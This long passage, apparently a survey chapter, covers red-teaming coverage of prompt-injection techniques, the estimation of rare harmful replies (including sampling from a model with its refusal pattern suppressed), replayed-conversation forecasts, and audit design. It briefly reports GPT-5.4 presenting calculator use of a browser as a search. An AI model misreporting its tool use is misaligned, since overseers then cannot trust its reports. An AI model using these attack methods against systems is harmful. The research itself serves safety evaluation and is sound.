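Damianakis and Psounis measured coverage of prompt injection techniques. Their system, AutoPI, uses a published taxonomy of 34 techniques and 132 narrower types. It writes an attack of each type for every scenario, reworks those that fail and stops at the first success. They compared AutoPI with other methods on about 950 scenarios, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

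| Method | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |
| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The success rates in the last four rows are for roughly equal amounts of computing, while the technique counts include longer runs of the two rival methods. The sweep covered the most techniques, but only the fixed attack succeeded in fewer scenarios. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, and over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. It used 21 techniques at least once, so its range was wider than that figure suggests.

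The comparison favours AutoPI in one respect, because the taxonomy that guided its attacks was also used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis therefore had a language model label every attack from its text alone, without being told which method had produced it. They also compared equal numbers of successes, 98 from each method. The sweep then covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On a measure of wording that didn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat the sweep over all scenarios combined, although the sweep led in those where the fixed attack had failed. The sweep did cover more techniques, but its lead was smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

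There is some evidence that it matters when red-teaming fails to cover some attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which a general adaptive attacker, with 150 attempts per scenario, broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to one technique broke it in 64%. The general attacker could also use that technique but had not fully exploited it. They also cite *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), in which adding attacks clustered on two templates to a model's safety training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

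### What a coverage score counts

Tests of the pharmacy's question-answering system could vary in at least four ways, and good coverage of one doesn't guarantee good coverage of another. A tester could word one dangerous question in a hundred ways, try different techniques for getting round the system's safeguards, look for different harms (such as overdoses and leaks of private records), or test the system in different situations, such as on a website and in an app that can also place orders.

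| Comparison | What was nearly the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Tava: first and third runs | Variety of wording, at 0.63 of its starting level in both | The leading technique's share of successes: 79% and 32% |
| Wei and colleagues: with and without the category requirement | Diversity score of the prompts: 0.81 and 0.78 | Categories of failure reached: 6 and 2 |
| He and colleagues: a stronger and a weaker attacker model | Evenness across attack methods: 0.78 and 0.77 | Evenness across consequences: 0.90 and 0.59 |

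Evenness here is 1 when the vulnerabilities are spread equally over all categories and 0 when they are all in one. The weaker attacker in the last row used as wide a mix of methods as the stronger one but mostly caused just a few kinds of harm.

A category can also be too broad. Suppose the pharmacy's testers have a category for wrong advice about medicines. One wrong answer about cough syrup is enough to cover it, and the score then stays the same whether or not anyone asks about the dangerous pairing. An archive that keeps the most harmful result in each category gives testers a reason to keep searching, but only if the judge can recognise how harmful a reply is. Most of these scores count every category equally, so severity doesn't affect them, and none estimates how likely a harmful output is in normal use.

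A taxonomy also contains only the categories its creators thought of. AutoPI's taxonomy covers how someone phrases an attack, but not where the text appears or what the attacker wants. If researchers added a newly discovered technique, a full score would be harder to reach, though the target would be no safer or more dangerous. A sweep can also miss techniques within the taxonomy: three worked for at least one rival method but never for AutoPI's sweep, perhaps because the sweep stopped at the first success in each scenario.

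The choice of judge can also narrow the search. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with a general content-safety judge might learn only to elicit profanity, even if the judge can detect many other harms. They therefore list the goals and measure success on each. This shows when a listed goal is being neglected, but goals that nobody lists still go untested. Even a listed goal may not be properly tested. In their experiments, the success rate on some unfamiliar goals was zero because the automatically written instructions had drifted from the original goal, so the attacker pursued something the final test didn't measure.

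### Failures outside the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red-teaming is too narrow because it focuses on the model, while many failures arise from how the model, its users and the surrounding organisation interact. They trace red-teaming to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games and later military planning, where a red team's task was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. In their view, looking for ways to make a finished model misbehave is only a small part of that task.

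They propose red-teaming the whole system as well as the model, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much, and what happens when one component passes bad data to another. The team would include lawyers, policy experts and specialists in the field where the system will be used.

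The pharmacy's customers could come to harm even if every reply were correct. The website might show one customer's answer to another, or staff might stop reading warnings because the system is nearly always right. A loop that checks only the model's replies would miss both failures. The remote assistant's wrong answer to the Waymo car in January 2026 was also a failure outside the model.

Some automated systems now test an agent's actions as well as the model's replies. He et al. treat a vulnerability as a path from hostile text, through the agent's reading and planning, to an action such as sending an email or changing a file. In one simulated case, the agent gave an outsider lasting access to private code. Whether the text does harm depends on what the agent can read and which tools it can use, so testing the model without those tools would miss the danger. GPT-Red also attacks agents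 at work, but it can normally alter only one tool's response or a limited set of files, so its search would not cover an attack that needed several coordinated changes.

Majumdar and colleagues support their case with history and experience from cybersecurity. They don't measure how many more failures a wider review finds, or what it costs. Such a review is harder to repeat after every software update than an automated loop, which can run thousands of attacks overnight. But a pharmacist on the review team might ask about dangerous combinations of medicines on the first day. Tava's attacker could have trained for another thousand updates without asking about them, unless one of its 96 assigned behaviours involved them.

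## Can rare language-model failures be measured before deployment?

Red-teaming can show that a model can fail, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know how often it will fail. For a single prompt, researchers can now estimate the probability of harmful replies as rare as about one in 10,000. They can also forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary conversations, down to roughly one message in tens of thousands. Forecasts of rarer failures assume that unseen failures resemble the ones in the sample.

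A failure can be rare because the prompt is unusual, like a question about two medicines that few people take together. It can also be rare because the *reply* is unusual. A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can answer the same question well a thousand times and badly once. The overall probability of failure combines the two:

P(failure) = Σ (probability of the prompt) × (probability of a bad reply to it)

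Suppose one pharmacy system always gives a dangerous reply to a certain question, which makes up one in a million of the questions it receives. Another system has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous reply to any question. Both fail once per million replies on average. A tester who keeps repeating an ordinary question will eventually see the second system fail, but never the first.

A one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply is a negligible risk for most individual users. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, it means one harmful reply a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. A billion queries a day would produce about a thousand harmful replies.

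### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how much testing only one reply per request can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. They first collected one *greedy* reply to each request, in which the model always chose the most probable next piece of text. They then drew 10,000 random replies to each request, and an automated judge scored all the replies.

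| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 5 requests to about 232. The 74.0% includes every request that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so it isn't a failure rate. But a test with one greedy reply per request would have missed most of the requests that can draw a harmful reply, and it would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe.

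With so many replies, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never produced one. The Olmo result suggests that the judge did better. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had a reply flagged as harmful, so if false alarms were equally likely for every request, they made up at most about one in 50,000 of its replies. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of the Llama figure.

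### Sampling from a less safe version

Few testers can generate 10,000 replies to every prompt. Angell and colleagues needed far fewer because they used importance sampling, with a less safe version of the model as the proposal distribution. To make this version, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and partly suppressed it. The altered model refuses less often, so it takes fewer samples to find harmful replies.

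Importance weights correct for the difference in how often the altered and original models write a given reply. If the altered model writes a harmful reply 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth of a failure.

An altered model that is too different from the original gives unstable estimates. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' probabilities at each step, and could also switch to the original model after the opening words. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for the rest.

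Estimates from 1,000 altered replies generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. It also worked for two other faults, flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, and the reduction in replies was largest where the fault was rarest.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply, 10,000 ordinary replies will contain one harmful reply on average, so they give only a very rough estimate to check the method against. The comparison also left out every request for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful replies, which would be about 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

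#### Harms that the altered model doesn't make more likely

Blending in the original model's probabilities ensures the altered model can write every reply the original can, which the weights require. A limited sample can still miss some kinds of reply. Angell and colleagues don't test what happens when the altered model fails to bring out some kind of harm, so what follows is an inference from the mathematics.

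Sampling from the altered model finds a certain harm sooner only if that model produces the harm more often than the original does. If it produces the harm less often, the estimate can be too low without any sign of the error, as when a tester's proposal distribution leaves out a failure region.

Blending limits the problem, but less so as the reply gets longer. Let α be the original model's share of the blend and T the number of text pieces written from it. The altered model's probability of writing a given reply can be as low as α^T times the original's. If the first ten pieces come from an even blend, this minimum is about a thousandth of the original probability. At that minimum, a tester who drew 1,000 replies from the altered model would have about the same chance of seeing the reply as one who drew a single reply from the original.

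Some harms have nothing to do with refusing. A pharmacy system that gives bad advice about the dangerous pairing answers a legitimate question wrongly, and a version that refuses less might not make that mistake any more often. Angell and colleagues built a different altered model for each fault they measured, so an overseer has to decide which harm to look for before building the model.

The comparison with ordinary sampling gives some protection against missed harms. If the altered model had missed a kind of harm that accounted for much of the harm in the 10,000 ordinary replies, the two estimates would have disagreed. But a harm too rare to appear in those replies could still be missing from both estimates.

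#### A small change of wording

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewording wasn't intended to make harmful replies more likely, but it often changed their estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

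Ordinary sampling, with 100 replies drawn to each of 100 requests, showed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimate. This confirms that wording matters a great deal, but it doesn't confirm the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in 100 billion. Nobody could draw enough ordinary replies to check those, and an estimate could also be very low because its sample missed the likelier harmful replies.

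The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on a closed commercial model. It also requires the tester to choose the prompts.

### Which prompts should get more replies?

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied how to choose which prompts to test further when a tester can collect only a few replies to most of them. They used two small open models and 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on categories in regulations and company policies. They collected five replies to each prompt, then 150 in a separate run.

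| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe share of all replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts that failed in the later 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Of those later failures, prompts in the top-ranked tenth | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |

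The overall rate hardly changed between the two runs, so five replies per prompt were enough to measure the average. But five were too few to find out which prompts could fail, because a prompt that fails once in 150 replies has a 97% chance of passing all five.

Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the early results and on features of the prompts, such as their meaning and wording. They used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed by their estimated likelihood of failing later. Repeating only the top tenth would find 2.5 times as many failing prompts for Qwen as repeating a random tenth, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. For Qwen, this would take about 74,000 more replies, compared with 738,000 to repeat all the prompts that had not yet failed.

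Most of the hidden failures, though, were outside the top tenth (589 of 790 for Qwen and 174 of 214 for Gemma). The ranking learns from the prompts that failed early, so it is a form of discrepancy-driven allocation. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to early failures, did nearly as well for Qwen and found 2.4 times as many failures as random choice. This is good evidence that many failures cluster, but it also suggests that a prompt which rarely fails and resembles no known failure will tend to rank low and so won't get the repeated checks that could expose it.

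Broadwater and Broadwater state that "discovery efficiency is not safety certification" and that a low score does not make a prompt safe. Their automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 replies, and the human judged about a fifth of the flagged replies acceptable. Some of the hidden failures may therefore be judging errors, which are more likely to affect a prompt when it gets 150 replies. A second test, on StrongREJECT, had too few hidden failures to add much. One condition had only two, and the ranking found one of them.

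### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Collecting more replies to the same prompts doesn't show how the model will respond to prompts outside the test set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller sample. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

They start by measuring each sampled prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even when no reply has failed yet, because a prompt with a 1% chance is closer to trouble than one with a 0.001% chance. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line to

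−log(−log p) against log n

Here p is set so that only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least p. The line's slope describes how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. If p is that chance, −log p has fallen by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

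Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

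When the worst of 90,000 prompts was forecast from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

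In a smaller test that was closer to practice, the team drew repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. But they gave no warning in 25% of the cases where the worst prompt in the larger set would succeed more than half the time and no prompt in the sample did.

They also used the forecasts to decide which of two attacker models should get the rest of a red-teaming budget. Following the forecasts led to the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same one. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

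#### When the tail has a separate source

The method assumes that the sampled prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and that the ten riskiest already belong to the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small for its ten riskiest prompts to reach that tail. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study changes in what users ask.

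An isolated failure region violates the second assumption. In the invented example, the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts was 2%. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the dangerous pairing, and the system fails on those prompts half the time, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The ten riskiest prompts in the sample are then all ordinary questions, and extending the line fitted to them gives 2%. But 100,000 prompts would include about ten on the pairing, so the worst prompt's true failure rate is at least 50%. A better fit to the ordinary prompts wouldn't help, because they contain no information about prompts on the pairing.

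Angell and colleagues used a related approach. They estimated the risk of 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. This test was easier than a real deployment because the requests were split at random, which put rewordings of nearly every original request in both groups. The 70% therefore contained new wording but hardly any new subjects.

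### Measuring failures on artificial prompts

To compute the probability of a failure, a tester needs a distribution of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces an artificial one for its method, RareTrap. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 points in the space that a small language model uses to represent pieces of text. The piece nearest to each point becomes part of the prompt. The 40 pieces need not form a sensible question. This approach lets anyone draw from exactly the same distribution, and the model under test can be closed.

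RareTrap scores severity by a reply's length or repetitiveness. A reply counts as a failure if it has at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) or a repetition score of at least 0.99 out of 1. These failures waste computing power, and the experiments didn't cover dangerous advice. Both scores can rise gradually, so Eshra and colleagues could use subset simulation to work towards the worst replies in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stages were set at 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens.

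They tested ten open models and two commercial ones. With prompts built from the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probabilities were:

| Model | Very long reply | Very repetitive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 6.4% |
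| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 1.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.61% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% | not tested |

The Claude estimate took 3,700 replies, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such failure. In four set-ups where Eshra and colleagues also sampled at random, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the random estimate. They don't claim to have validated estimates of much smaller probabilities.

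The figures depend heavily on the small model that supplies the prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote very long replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own representation of text, but to only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or one model before and after a repair, but a developer can't multiply them by the number of daily users to predict how many people will see a failure.

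A staged search also needs a score that changes gradually as it approaches a failure. Reply length can increase gradually, but a system that confuses two medicines may be right about every similar pair, so the search would have no near-failures to guide it.

### Replaying real conversations

Testing a model on what users have recently written is the most direct way to learn how it will behave with them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations reveal little about how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too little, don't represent normal use and are recognisable as tests. Their team at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply from each and had the new model write a new one. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour,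 such as producing banned content or lying about using a tool.

Replaying conversations makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared predictions with what happened after three releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final predictions after the release but before looking at the results. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

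OpenAI's existing tests followed past errors by using "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, these prompts correctly predicted a rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, while replaying a random sample of conversations did so in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases is a small number, but the result fits the distinction between discovering failures and estimating how often they occur.

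A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But developers most need to know about the categories where the rate changed by at least half, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those 11.

Some errors were large. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the way tools behave, and expect to reduce them. The same graders produced both the predictions and the later measurements, so both would miss any kind of failure the graders can't detect, and the two would still agree.

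#### How rare is too rare?

With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies, assuming they would notice anything that appeared ten or more times in their audit. OpenAI says the rarest behaviours it can measure occur in about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones, but it would happen 100 times a day at a billion conversations a day.

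Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by oversampling conversations that are more likely to cause misbehaviour, then correcting for the uneven sampling. This would carry the risks of importance sampling, and they have not yet tested it in this setting. OpenAI describes the simulation as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks.

Replaying also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. This assumption was fairly good for the GPT-5 releases. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. But users may ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one. If the pharmacy's next system can place orders as well as answer questions, last month's messages will contain few requests to order anything, and replaying all million of them would reveal little about what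 happens when a customer orders two medicines that are unsafe together.

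## How much checking should go to places with no known errors?

Replaying last month's messages or following last month's errors probably won't reveal a failure that is unlike anything in the record. The simplest protection is an *exploration floor*, a minimum share of checks that every region receives regardless of what past checks found. A floor leaves fewer checks for places with known errors, and it does little against the rarest failures. How high to set it depends on how much harm an unseen failure could do.

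### Mixing random checks with targeted ones

If the pharmacist has a list of regions, a floor can be a fixed number of checks for each, though this doesn't protect regions missing from the list. Twenty checks in a region have at least a 95% chance of finding an error if the system gets 14% or more of its replies there wrong, however rarely customers ask about it.

A *defensive mixture* needs no list. The tester draws a share a of the samples from the nominal distribution and the rest from the targeted one. If p(x) is an input's probability in normal use and t(x) its probability under the targeted distribution, its probability under the mixture is

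q(x) = a × p(x) + (1 − a) × t(x)

The second term can't be negative, so q(x) is at least a × p(x), and the importance weight p(x)/q(x) can't exceed 1/a. With a = 0.1, no weight is above 10. This bound also limits the relative variance of one sample to 1/(aP) − 1, where P is the total failure probability, so 10,000 samples from the mixture are at worst about as good as 1,000 purely random ones.

In the earlier normal-distribution example, the system fails at 4 or above and at −3 or below, and a tester who sampled only from N(4, 1) got an estimate 44 times too low. With a = 0.1, about 1,000 of the 10,000 samples come from normal use. The missed region has a probability of 0.00135, so the tester can expect 1.35 hits there and has a 74% chance of at least one. Each hit has a weight of almost exactly 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate.

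| Hits in the missed region | Chance | Estimate (true value 0.00138) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.00103 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.00203 |
| 3 or more | 15% | 0.00303 or more |

The mixture is much better at finding the second region than at measuring it. Its typical error is 84%, compared with 27% for 10,000 purely random samples. But a single hit is enough to show that the second region exists, and a new proposal aimed at both regions can then measure it to within about 3%. Using the mixture raises the typical error for the region at 4 or above only from 2.1% to 2.3%. In the 26% of runs without a hit, the tester still gets the wrong answer with a small margin of error.

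The same floor does almost nothing for a region with a probability mass of 10⁻⁸. A thousand random samples have a one-in-100,000 chance of landing there even once, and a 95% chance would take 300 million samples. The weights still can't exceed 10, but that only guarantees that the mixture is not much worse than a smaller random sample, which would almost never find the region either.

The pharmacist's dangerous pairing lies between these cases. If 1,000 of each month's 10,000 checks are random, they have about a 5% chance each month of exposing a dangerous reply. The chance of having found at least one reaches 50% after 14 months.

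### Audits with a guaranteed minimum chance

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) build a minimum level of checking into an adaptive audit. They studied biodiversity credits, which pay landowners for measured improvements in wildlife. Software labels the animals in sensor records, and experts can check only some of the labels. In 33,403 records from Kenya, the diversity score was 8.16 using the submitted labels and 4.94 using the experts' labels.

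The method sorts the records into groups and chooses the group for the next audit with probability

ε × (group's share of unaudited records) + (1 − ε) × (group's share under Neyman allocation)

The first term is a floor that gives every unaudited record some chance of selection, so inverse weighting produces an unbiased estimate however bad the predictions are. Without it, a group with a predicted error rate of zero would never be audited, just like the stratum whose pilot found no errors. Lin and colleagues also derive the best allocation when an overseer sets a minimum probability for each group. If the predictions are exact, it assigns the minimum to any group that would get less under Neyman allocation, and divides the remaining probability among the other groups by the Neyman rule.

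They compared this with random auditing on four datasets, using the same statistical method for both. They aimed to measure the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points.

| Dataset | Random audits needed | Adaptive audits needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife | 814 | 603 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (pictures) | 980 | 790 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (pictures) | 1,539 | 1,394 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 293 | 281 | 4% |

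So an audit can keep a floor and still save checks by targeting. But the guarantee covers the overall figure, not each group. A group with 0.01% of the records gets only 0.01% of the floor's audits, so the floor could easily miss a small group with severe errors.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and targeted audits. Its targeted audits, called *operational* audits, go mostly to tax returns that look likely to understate what the taxpayer owes. Its National Research Program examines a random sample of returns almost line by line, sampling different types of taxpayer at different rates. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train the scoring system that helps choose returns for operational audits. The system isn't trained on the results of operational audits,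 so its past choices can't reinforce themselves as they did in the urn model of police patrols.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. The researchers, who included IRS staff, used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew how much tax each return had understated. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, using 500 facts about each, and received the results a year later. The researchers ran every method on the same 20 random subsets of the data.

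One method audited only the returns with the highest predicted understatement. Another chose most of its audits that way and 10% at random. Both used the prediction model to estimate the average understatement in the whole population.

The researchers' own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts returns into groups by predicted understatement. It gives groups with higher predictions a greater chance of selection and picks returns at random within each group. It then corrects the estimate by weighting each selected return by the inverse of its chance of selection. The IRS could also set an exploration floor, a minimum chance of selection for every group.

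| Method | Unreported tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

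All three targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random auditing, and the differences among them could be due to chance. Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut the bias in the estimates by more than half. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all of the bias, but its estimates varied more from run to run than those from purely random audits.

Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 15% for random audits, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, 10% for the highest predictions plus the random tenth, and 25% for adaptive bin sampling. Adding some random audits to the model's picks was therefore the most accurate method, but Henderson and colleagues consider a model-based estimate without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. They could measure the bias only because they had audit results for the whole pool, which a tax agency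 would not have.

In the experiment, auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most tax, so the results don't show that random audits pay for themselves. This strategy may have worked because errors in the predictions and changes among taxpayers led the algorithm to a varied set of returns anyway. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. They also didn't count new kinds of evasion, so their results provide little evidence about how useful random audits are for discovering them.

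#### Who bears the cost

Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. More than half of the random audits in the experiment found less than $200. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, describes people selected for research audits as "guinea pigs". Even if they have paid everything they owe, they lose time, may have to pay for professional help and may suffer emotionally. One proposal at a 1995 congressional hearing on an earlier random audit programme was to compensate them, which would move the cost to the government without changing the sample. This objection is much weaker for random checks of a pharmacy system's replies, which take the pharmacist's time but require nothing from the customer.

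The IRS was auditing about 15,000 returns a year at random in the late 2010s. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the number had been falling and that the agency was under pressure to reduce it further. The agency's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. That makes random audits harder to staff, though it doesn't establish how many the IRS still does.

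The agency has also delayed publishing its latest tax gap figure, as Bell reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026). In *Tax Fraud* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that tax fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The estimate relies partly on simulating undetected fraud within the tax gap. The top of the range is 2.6 times the bottom, which gives some idea of how uncertain such losses are.

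### Other ways to reach neglected regions

Random checks require no theory about where failures are. Other remedies can be much more efficient, but each depends on something the overseer must know or assume.

| Remedy | What it depends on | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting checks by severity | Knowing which failures would do the most harm | Harms nobody has considered |
| Rewarding only new findings | A good way to tell new findings from old ones | A small failure region inside a familiar category |
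| Spreading checks evenly over regions | Regions that separate failures from safe inputs | Failures scattered thinly through a large region |
| Probing where past records are thin | Knowing how people will use the system | Rare situations, however severe |
| Using reports from outside | Outsiders who notice failures and report them | Harm that nobody connects with the system |

#### Weighting by severity

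Lin and colleagues tested the first remedy by comparing two adaptive auditing methods. One considered only how uncertain each label was, and the other also considered how much a correction would change the final score. Labelling cattle as lions, for example, can add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common, similar species may hardly change the score. Across five tasks, including the Kenyan diversity score, weighting by consequence reduced the number of audits by 6% to 38%. However, this method used an exact formula for the consequence of every possible correction, which the pharmacist doesn't have for wrong answers about medicines.

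#### Rewarding only new findings

Chai, a system that looks for security flaws in cryptographic software, stops rewarding a search for finding the same thing again. Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Chai*, noticed that parallel searches by the same AI model kept returning to the best-known attacks. They therefore divided the possible tests into units, each combining a type of change with the behaviour it is meant to disrupt. Every unit gets one turn before any gets a second, and it earns credit only for behaviour that no earlier test has produced. After that, the next turn goes to the unit with the highest score under a standard rule called UCB1:

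score = average yield + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of turns so far, and n is the number this unit has had. The second term brings the search back to neglected units, as the bonus in Lakkaraju and colleagues' method does.

This protection is weaker than a fixed floor. Suppose there are two units, one that finds something new on 30% of its turns and another that has never found anything. The second will get about 160 of the first 10,000 turns (1.6%), but only about 230 of the first 100,000 (0.2%). In practice, the first unit would probably run out of new findings, and the reward rule would then move turns elsewhere. Villa and colleagues did not test Chai without this allocation rule, so the flaws Chai found aren't evidence for the rule itself.

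#### Spreading checks evenly

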